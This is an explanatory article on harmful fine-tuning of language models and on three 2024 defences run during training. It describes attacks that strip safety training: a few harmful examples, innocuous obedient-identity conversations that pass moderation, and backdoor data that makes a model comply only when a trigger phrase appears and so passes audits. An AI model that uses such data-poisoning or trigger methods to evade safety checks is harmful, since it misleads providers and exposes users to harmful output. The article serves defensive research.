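# Defences that keep a language model safe during fine-tuning: constrained objectives, safety prefixes and drift limits

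## How fine-tuning removes a model's safety training

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing, at each step, a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer first trains the model on a vast body of text, then on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions. This second stage includes safety training, also called safety alignment, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, paired with refusals, until it usually refuses them.

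Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new, usually small, set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model on its past support conversations so that the model answers in the company's format and tone. AI companies such as OpenAI have sold this as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them and hosts the result. This training can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A handful of harmful examples is enough, and harmless data sometimes has the same effect to a lesser degree. In 2024 three research groups published defences that a provider can run during the customer's training.

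### From safety training to the customer's model

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the usual pipeline. The provider aligns the model, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people prefer. The customer uploads data, and the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on it and runs the new model on its own servers. Providers do not usually repeat the safety training after each job, because the safety dataset is large and running it again for every customer would cost too much. Another round could also undo some of what the model has just learned about the customer's task.

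Each example in the customer's file normally has a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message and the answer the customer wants. Standard fine-tuning, or SFT, raises the probability of that answer. Write $x$ for everything that comes before the answer, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. For a model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the loss on one example is

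$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative log of the probability the model gives each token in the example answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each gradient step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. The formula has no term for safety, so training makes the example answer more likely whether it is a refusal or helps with a crime.

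### The 2023 finding

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main models. By October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning could break the model's safety training. They collected sets of 10, 50 and 100 conversations in which an assistant complies with a harmful request, and trained the model on each set for five epochs (passes through the data). They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions from eleven categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

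Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a fully harmful answer to 1.8% of the instructions. Training on ten examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, raised this to 88.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps. Ten examples could hardly cover eleven categories of harm, so the model had largely stopped refusing rather than just memorised some bad answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo also kept most of its general ability, scoring 8.00 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test, before the attack and 7.46 after training on the hundred harmful examples.

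Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, later traced the speed of the collapse to the first few tokens of the model's answers. Both 2023 models are long superseded, but the problem has apparently not disappeared entirely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, re-ran a range of attacks on newer open models and found that results varied greatly between models. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had become much less effective, but harmless fine-tuning data could still weaken the safety of instruction-tuned models.

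### What the data contains

Harmful fine-tuning is any fine-tuning that weakens safety training, whether or not the customer means it to. The crudest kind uses plainly harmful examples like those above, which a provider may notice if it inspects uploads.

Screening the training data is much less likely to catch examples that teach the model an obedient identity. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the assistant either describes itself as completely obedient or carries out a harmless request after a fixed, agreeable opening. None contained toxic language, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 grader flagged any of them. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 87.3% of the test instructions, up from zero before fine-tuning.

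Fine-tuning data with a hidden trigger defeats a different check, the safety test that a provider might run on the finished model. Half of the examples pair harmful requests containing a fixed phrase with full answers, and the other half pair ordinary harmful requests with refusals. Training on this data creates a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 4.2% of harmful instructions in their usual wording, which would look fine in an audit, and 63.3% when the phrase was added.

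Customers seldom upload only harmful text, so later experiments mix a small share of it, called the harmful ratio, into the data for an ordinary task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to label the sentiment of film reviews. A moderation model flagged 34.6% of its answers to malicious prompts after training on clean data, and 49.1% after training with a harmful ratio of 5%. Accuracy on the reviews was 95.3% both times, so a provider watching only the customer's task would have seen no difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, found the same with a more practical task. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries, with and without 100 harmful examples mixed in. The summaries were equally good, but the model failed to refuse 72.0% of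 harmful requests after training with the harmful examples and 6.6% after training without them.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. After one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of fully harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The effect depends on the task and the model. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training on school mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. The rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT barely changed on either task.

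### What the provider can and cannot do

These experiments share a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about who can do what. The customer chooses the training data and can send the trained model any request, but does not choose the training algorithm and has almost no control over its settings. OpenAI's 2023 service, for example, let customers set only the number of epochs. The provider controls everything else, so it can filter or alter the data, change the loss, add its own examples, and put text in front of each request to the trained model. In their survey, Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider has a set of harmful requests with safe answers and perhaps a set with harmful answers. This second set must not overlap with the attacker's data, because testing a defence on attacks it has already seen would not show that it works on new ones.

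The survey treats careless customers who have not checked their own data as the more common case. It suggests a rather elaborate motive for deliberate attackers, who would want to make the provider legally liable for harmful text sent from its own servers. Attackers in the 2023 paper have a simpler motive. They want a capable model without restrictions.

Filtering uploads helps, but a provider cannot rely on it to separate harmful data from harmless data. When Qi and colleagues ran existing moderation tools over their 100 harmful answers, OpenAI's tool flagged 21%, Perspective 17% and Detoxify 27%. GPT-4, with a detailed policy in its prompt, flagged all 100 but none of the obedient-identity set. The moderation model in Huang and colleagues' work on Lisa misses 7.71% of harmful examples, which would let through about 77 in a file of 5,000 examples where 20% are harmful. Ten were enough to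 break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, though they were not mixed with ordinary data. Filtering also cannot help when harmless data weakens safety training, because there are no harmful examples to remove.

The threat model leaves out anyone who holds the weights. A person who downloads an open model can fine-tune it with any loss and any data, and has no reason to use a defence. The defences below therefore protect only hosted services.

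Researchers sort defences by when they act:

- **Before fine-tuning**, the provider hardens the aligned model in advance. Vaccine, an earlier method from the Georgia Tech group behind Lisa, trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. The provider pays for this once, but the protection can still give way when the customer's task needs many training steps.
- **During fine-tuning**, the provider changes the customer's training run, and so bears some extra cost on every job.
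- **After fine-tuning**, the provider repairs the finished model, for example by merging it with a safer one.

The three 2024 defences belong to the middle group. Qi and colleagues' constrained objective replaces the standard loss with one that limits change at the first tokens of the answer. Wang and colleagues add a few safety examples marked with a secret prefix, then put the same prefix before every request once the model is in use, so their method also acts after training. Huang and colleagues' Lisa alternates between the provider's safety data and the customer's data, and limits how far the weights move in each turn. None of these defences is likely to stop every attack. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, defences that act at one stage rarely worked against attacks made at another.

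A defence has to meet two conditions, which the survey takes from earlier work. Resistance means the model stays safe even after many training steps on the customer's data. Stability means it learns the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. For example, refusing to train at all would give perfect resistance.

### Mixing in safety examples

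The simplest defence during fine-tuning is to add safety examples (harmful requests answered with refusals) to the customer's file and train on all of it with the standard loss. The refusals then push the weights in the opposite direction from any harmful examples.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the data contained 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples cut the share of fully harmful answers from 91.8% to 72.1%, adding 50 cut it to 26.4%, and adding 100 cut it to 23.0%. When the data contained ten obedient-identity conversations, adding ten safety examples cut the share from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca, the gain was smaller and soon stopped growing: the share was 31.8% with no safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Mixing in safety examples helped in every case but never fully restored the model's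 original safety.

Mixing is also weak when safety examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues mixed 11 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones. The share of requests the model did not refuse fell from 94.9% to 34.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 75.6% to 60.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing is the baseline that the three defences try to improve on, and each changes it differently. Wang and colleagues keep the same 11 examples and add the prefix, Huang and colleagues train on the safety data in separate turns, and Qi and colleagues' objective uses no safety data.

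### Three ways to count a harmful answer

Most of these papers report a percentage that falls when a defence works. What they count differs, and so do the names.

Wang and colleagues check answers for 29 refusal phrases, including "I cannot", "I apologize", "illegal" and "unethical". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 275 harmful questions whose answers contain none of these phrases. They also report an average grade from GPT-4.

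Both papers led by Qi give GPT-4 the usage policy, the request and the answer, and ask for a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning the answer completely fulfils the harmful request, counts towards the percentage of harmful answers. An answer that includes prohibited content but does not fully serve the request scores 4 and counts as safe. To check GPT-4's scores, four of the 2023 authors graded 400 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4 had a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.79 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.54 on the full five-point scale.

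Huang and colleagues pass each answer to the moderation model from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The model labels the answer harmless or assigns it to categories such as theft or financial crime. The harmful score is the share of answers the model flags as unsafe.

In one example from the 2023 experiments, a fine-tuned model was asked for instructions to knock a company's website offline. It gave the steps and ended by saying that such attacks are illegal and unethical. GPT-4 scored the answer 5, so it counts as a successful attack in Qi and colleagues' papers. The same answer counts as a refusal under Wang and colleagues' rule, because its closing line matches three entries on their list. In Huang and colleagues' work, the result would depend on how the moderation model classified the text.

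The errors run in both directions, which rules out a simple correction. Another fine-tuned model, asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one that found no link. A keyword check counts the article as harmful because it contains no refusal phrase, while GPT-4 gave it the safest score. The gap can also be large over a whole test. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, Qi and colleagues' own keyword check flagged 44.6% as harmful, the GPT-4 judge 31.8% and OpenAI's moderation tool 1.8%.

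The models and training settings also differ between papers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 100 harmful examples, with no defence, gave harmful response rates of 80.0% in the 2023 paper, 88.9% in Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper and 94.9% in Wang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues aligned their own copy of the base Llama 2 model, which had a harmful score of nearly 34% before they trained it on any harmful data. A harmful score of 40% in their work may therefore be a good result, while an ASR of 40% in Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper or Wang and colleagues' would be a failure. A defence can be compared more reliably with the undefended model in the same paper.

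## Why a few training steps are enough

The 2023 attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat with ten harmful examples took five gradient steps. Five steps change a model's weights only slightly, so its safety must have been easy to undo. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues attributed this to shallow safety alignment, their term for the finding that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens and leaves later ones much as they were. Their constrained objective is based on this finding.

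### The refusal opening

Aligned models refuse with stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat their 330 harmful test instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To test how much these few words matter, they used base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. They started each answer with a fixed refusal phrase, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table gives the share of fully harmful answers.

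| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their answers began with the longest refusal phrase, the base models were about as safe as the aligned versions, which gave harmful answers 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time without a supplied phrase. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that text that starts by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to start its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

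That experiment shows only that the shortcut exists. To see whether real safety training takes it, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token. They paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training. At each position $k$ they gave both models the instruction $x$ and the harmful answer up to that point, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the KL divergence:

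$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If only two tokens were possible, and the aligned model gave the refusing one a probability of 0.9 where the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.76. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Some way into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were much like the base model's.

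An aligned model is therefore vulnerable whenever its answer starts some other way. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of harmful answers and let it continue, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after forty. They also describe an extreme case, a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer zero probability but, once that token is there, writes the rest with certainty. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes any ordinary safety test, but changing only the first token makes it write the harmful answer.

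### Why safety training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples developers train on. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse at the start, and nobody naturally writes half a set of harmful instructions and then declines. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers. Once the model learns to refuse at the start, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the developer has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

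*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) identifies another cause in the training objectives. To keep a model useful, common methods penalise it for moving away from its starting point, which favours changing a few opening tokens over changing whole answers.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some position $t_c$ in a response, the base model gives the next token a probability of more than $1-\epsilon$. They prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the model's raw scores change with the weights. Tokens after $t_c$ therefore add almost nothing to the loss gradient, because the model is already nearly certain of them. The result also holds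 over many training steps if the learning rate is small enough, and it covers both training on example refusals and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The measurements by Lyu and colleagues support the direction of the argument better than its exact form. The team ran the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below 1. At 0.5 the bound is no tighter than the limit that holds for any set of probabilities, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these models. The researchers acknowledge the gap and treat the measurements as a softer version of their assumption.

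*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow refusals to how language models train on sequences in general. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive stronger gradients, and later positions stay under-trained. But this would apply to all training on text, so it cannot by itself explain why refusals in particular are so shallow.

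### Six steps on harmful data

Harmful examples produce the largest gradients on the first tokens of the answer, where safety training changed the model most. A model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible token. For the token that appears in the example answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient has size 0.1 if $p$ is 0.9, and 0.99 if $p$ is 0.01. After a harmful request, an aligned model gives a helpful opening a tiny probability, so the gradients there are large. Safety training hardly changed the probabilities of later tokens in the harmful answer, so those tokens are already fairly likely and their gradients are smaller.

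Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 64 examples per step. The loss and gradient were far larger at the first few token positions than at later ones. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had seen each example fewer than four times on average. On the test instructions, its predictions had moved furthest from the aligned model's at the opening tokens.

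The base model already knew how to help with crimes, and the attack only had to change how answers begin.

### Why harmless data does similar damage

Qi and colleagues found large gradients at the first tokens even in ordinary customer data, which contains no harmful openings. Instruction training makes models very likely to begin answers to harmless requests with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a customer's examples often begin directly with the summary or the database query. The model gives the first token of these answers a low probability, so the first training steps are large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps overshoot and also disturb the refusal phrases, because those occupy the same few positions.

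Nearly all the harm to Llama-2-7B-Chat came in the first ten steps of fine-tuning. After ten steps, its ASR had reached 22.1% on a dataset of dialogue summaries and 13.6% on a dataset of database queries. Full runs of more than 600 steps ended at 23.4% and 15.4%, respectively.

A later check in the same paper is more persuasive because it changes only the early steps. Qi and colleagues repeated the standard fine-tuning but raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up. ASR was then 3.8% after the summarising run and 3.3% after the database run, and the models did the customer's task as well as before. Warm-up did not help against 100 harmful examples, where ASR was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without, because such examples keep moving the model in the same direction even when training starts gently. The damage from harmless data therefore seems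 to come mostly from large early steps, which a provider can avoid with little effort.

Later work found the same pattern in other data. In *DataShield* (2026), a model's predictions on harmful requests shifted, mainly at the opening tokens, after fine-tuning on the harmless examples that most endangered safety. Fine-tuning on low-risk examples barely changed them. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found that, on harmful telecoms requests, models fine-tuned on telecoms data differed from the unaligned base model over the first few tokens and then quickly converged towards it.

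Researchers disagree more about the underlying cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. Safety may depend on a small share of the weights, the model may revert to the behaviour it learned in its much larger pretraining, or the customer's data may be too similar to the data used for safety training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks for safety in particular vocabulary words, wherever they occur in the answer.

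Gradient conflict, another popular explanation, can worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it. On this account, a few unusual harmless examples push the weights directly against the safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3% to 63.6%. The 100 examples that conflicted least with safety still raised Llama's ASR to 52.7%.

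Guo and colleagues then measured, after each layer of a fine-tuned Llama model, whether it leaned towards refusing or complying at the first position of its answer. The refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations (its internal values) from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at that position restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. Supplying the words "I'm sorry" also helped, cutting the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model with extra training on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with only 256. Training on ten safety examples brought the ASR down to 0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the last layers, which they say decide whether the model refuses a harm it has recognised. This mechanism differs from missing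 stock phrases, but it places the failure at the same point in the answer.

Their training runs were rather harsh. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples, so the model had lost more than its refusals. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the ASR at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, and Llama's MMLU score hardly moved. This protection weakened with more data, and Llama's ASR with LoRA was 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

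Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Safety Offset Learning*, that harmless data makes a model less safe when it trains the model to answer questions it would at first have refused. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, and harm scores stayed close to their starting values, averaging between 1.00 and 1.69 on a scale of 1 to 5 across three safety benchmarks. Training on harmless examples that the models had tended to refuse raised the scores to between 1.92 and 2.82, although a moderation model flagged none of those examples. They also compared four sets of examples with identical answers. As the share of questions that the model first refused rose from 6% to 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03 on one of the benchmarks.

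These results are compatible with a failure at the first tokens, because a model about to refuse gives a helpful opening a low probability and so receives a large gradient there. They are evidence against missing stock phrases being the whole explanation, because ordinary Alpaca answers tend to lack those phrases too. Some of the difference may come from LoRA, which gave the models substantial protection in Guo and colleagues' tests.

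### Training answers that turn back to refusal

If shallow safety training is the weakness, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues tested this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that it breaks off and refuses. The text reads oddly, as no person would write it, and for that reason ordinary safety data does not contain it. The loss is

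$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The second term covers harmless requests $x'$ from Alpaca, with answers $y'$ that the original model wrote, to keep its everyday behaviour the same. Half the time $k$ is zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on 256 such harmful requests and refusals.

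The divergence from the base model was now much higher at later tokens of harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the ASR was 2.8%, down from 42.1%, and with forty tokens it was 4.5%, down from 57.0%. The ASR also fell for other kinds of attack, from 36.5% to 18.4% for an automated search for text that makes a model comply, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated sampling with varied settings. The model lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the new model's answers 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% before.

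Protection against fine-tuning was much weaker. The table shows the ASR after standard fine-tuning for the original model and the model with recovery training.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
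| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training almost removed the damage from harmless data, but a customer with harmful data could still break the model more than half the time. Deeper training gives an attack more to undo, but harmful examples probably still undo it because they also supply gradients at the later tokens. The method may be able to do better than it did in this test, because Qi and colleagues had no access to Llama's original safety training and could only add recovery examples to the finished model.

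Lyu and colleagues argue that greater depth helps but is not enough. They repeated the recovery training and then tested the model with 25 tokens of harmful text. The ASR was 3.8% when the text opened the answer and 18.4% when it appeared partway through a refusal, because the model tended to continue whatever it had most recently begun. Training with harmful text at many positions, and choosing the position where the model was most likely to go wrong, cut the mid-refusal ASR to 2.7% but raised the ASR at the start of the answer to 6.5%. These are attacks on a finished model, so we don't yet know whether this training would also withstand harmful fine-tuning.

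### Models that reason before they answer

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so their refusals no longer start with the first output tokens.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether this reasoning affects the decision. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had four open models write five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed far more often than answers from different chains, so the reasoning influenced the outcome. They then traced when the outcome became fixed for the 32 prompts where it varied most. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the opening sentence of the reasoning often settled it. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average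 compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training teaches it to reason about policy, the decision formed more gradually.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that a model's reasoning often has little effect on whether it refuses. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 across four open models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first word alone predicted almost nothing. The outcome rarely changed once a model had written about 20% of its reasoning, and switching the reasoning on or off left the majority decision the same for 70–97% of prompts.

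Both studies included GPT-OSS-20B, and their results probably differ because they selected prompts differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced prompts chosen because the outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of them presumably easy to decide. Either way, the early part of the reasoning has much of the influence that the first words of an answer have in older models.

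Reasoning models can also fail later in their output. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined several reasoning models with only partial safety training. Their internal signal for refusing stayed high through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at its last tokens, just before the answer. A defence that protected only the first output tokens would not cover that point.

Safety training need not be shallow in these models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the output on harmful requests and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding, and the change from training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. These measurements show where training changed a model, but they don't show that the change would survive fine-tuning on a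 customer's data. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model also diverged from its base at later tokens, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised its ASR to 55.2%.

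## A fine-tuning objective that protects the first output tokens

If fine-tuning makes a model unsafe mainly by changing how its answers begin, a provider could keep the model's predictions for the first few tokens close to the original and let the customer's data change the rest. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed a loss that does this, which they call a constrained objective, and named training with it Constrained SFT. It uses only the customer's examples and the aligned model, so the provider does not have to collect harmful requests or write refusals. They also used it to test their theory that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens. If restricting only the first five tokens kept a model safe, that would be further evidence for the theory.

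### Building the loss

Standard fine-tuning gives each token of the example answer a loss of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This loss keeps falling until the token's probability reaches 1, however unlikely the token was under the aligned model. Qi and colleagues start by measuring the token's probability against the aligned model's:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

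When fine-tuning begins, the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm becomes positive once training has made the token more likely than before. Using the ratio does not by itself change training. The aligned model's probability is fixed for each token in the data, so dividing by it shifts the loss by a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged.

The difference comes from multiplying the log ratio by a positive number $\beta_t$ and applying the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid flattens as its input grows above 0. It rises from 0.50 to 0.88 between inputs of 0 and 2, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 between 4 and 6. Therefore, if a token is already much more likely than it was under the aligned model, a further increase adds little to the sigmoid's output. The value of $\beta_t$, which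 is set separately for each position in the answer, controls how soon this flattening happens.

Write $\ell_t$ for the log ratio above. The loss is the negative logarithm of the sigmoid, scaled by $2/\beta_t$ and added up over the answer:

$$\sum_{t} -\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma(\beta_t\, \ell_t)$$

Training minimises the average of this sum over the customer's examples.

A second way of writing the loss is easier to work with. Let $\Delta_t$ be the aligned model's log probability for the token minus the fine-tuned model's, so that $\Delta_t$ is negative when training has made the token more likely. Because $-\log \sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^z)$, the loss at one position is

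$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\, S(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad S(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The function $S$ is the softplus, a smoothed version of $\max(z, 0)$ that is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large.

### Small and large β

When $\beta_t$ is small, the softplus is nearly a straight line over the range that matters, and the loss is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log 2 + \Delta_t$$

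with an error of at most $\beta_t \Delta_t^2 / 2$. The first term is a constant, and $\Delta_t$ differs from the cross-entropy loss only by another constant, the aligned model's log probability. So a small $\beta_t$ gives ordinary fine-tuning.

When $\beta_t$ is large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, which is positive while the token is less likely than under the aligned model and zero otherwise. Raising the token's probability above the aligned model's therefore does not reduce the loss, whatever the customer's data contains.

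Qi and colleagues also prove that if every token in the vocabulary sometimes follows each context in the data, the large-$\beta$ loss reaches zero only when the fine-tuned model's probabilities equal the aligned model's. Zero loss then requires every token to be at least as likely as before, and since probabilities add up to 1, none can be more likely. Real customer data almost never meets this condition, because a file usually has one answer to each request. The loss is then zero whenever the tokens of that answer are at least as likely as before, so the model can still change in other ways. The theorem shows what a large $\beta_t$ favours, but it does not guarantee that the model stays unchanged.

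### The weight on each token's gradient

The gradient makes the effect on training clearer. The derivative of the softplus is the sigmoid, and the factor $2/\beta_t$ cancels the $\beta_t$ inside, which gives

$$\nabla\left(\frac{2}{\beta_t} S(\beta_t \Delta_t)\right) = -\,w_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

Without $w_t$, this is the gradient of cross-entropy, so the constrained objective is ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each token that changes during training. The weight is $2/(1 + r^{\beta_t})$, where $r$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for the token divided by the aligned model's.

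Suppose the aligned model gave a token a probability of 0.01. The table shows the weight on its gradient at various points in training, for the three values of $\beta$ that Qi and colleagues used.

| Probability now | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.074 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

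When the probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.074, the log ratio is almost exactly 2. At β = 2 the weight is $2\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.04, so the token has lost 96% of its influence on the model's parameters. At β = 0.5 it keeps a little over half, and at β = 0.1 it keeps 90%. Raising the token's probability from 0.074 to 1 would still lower the cross-entropy loss by 2.6, but it would lower the constrained loss at β = 2 by only 0.018.

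The weight depends on the ratio, so the constraint is tightest on tokens to which the aligned model gave the lowest probabilities. A token that started at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so its weight at β = 2 never falls below 0.4. The opening of a harmful answer may start at one in a million and become a thousand times more likely while still being rare, so its weight can fall much further. This helps the defence because the aligned model gives compliant openings tiny probabilities after a harmful request.

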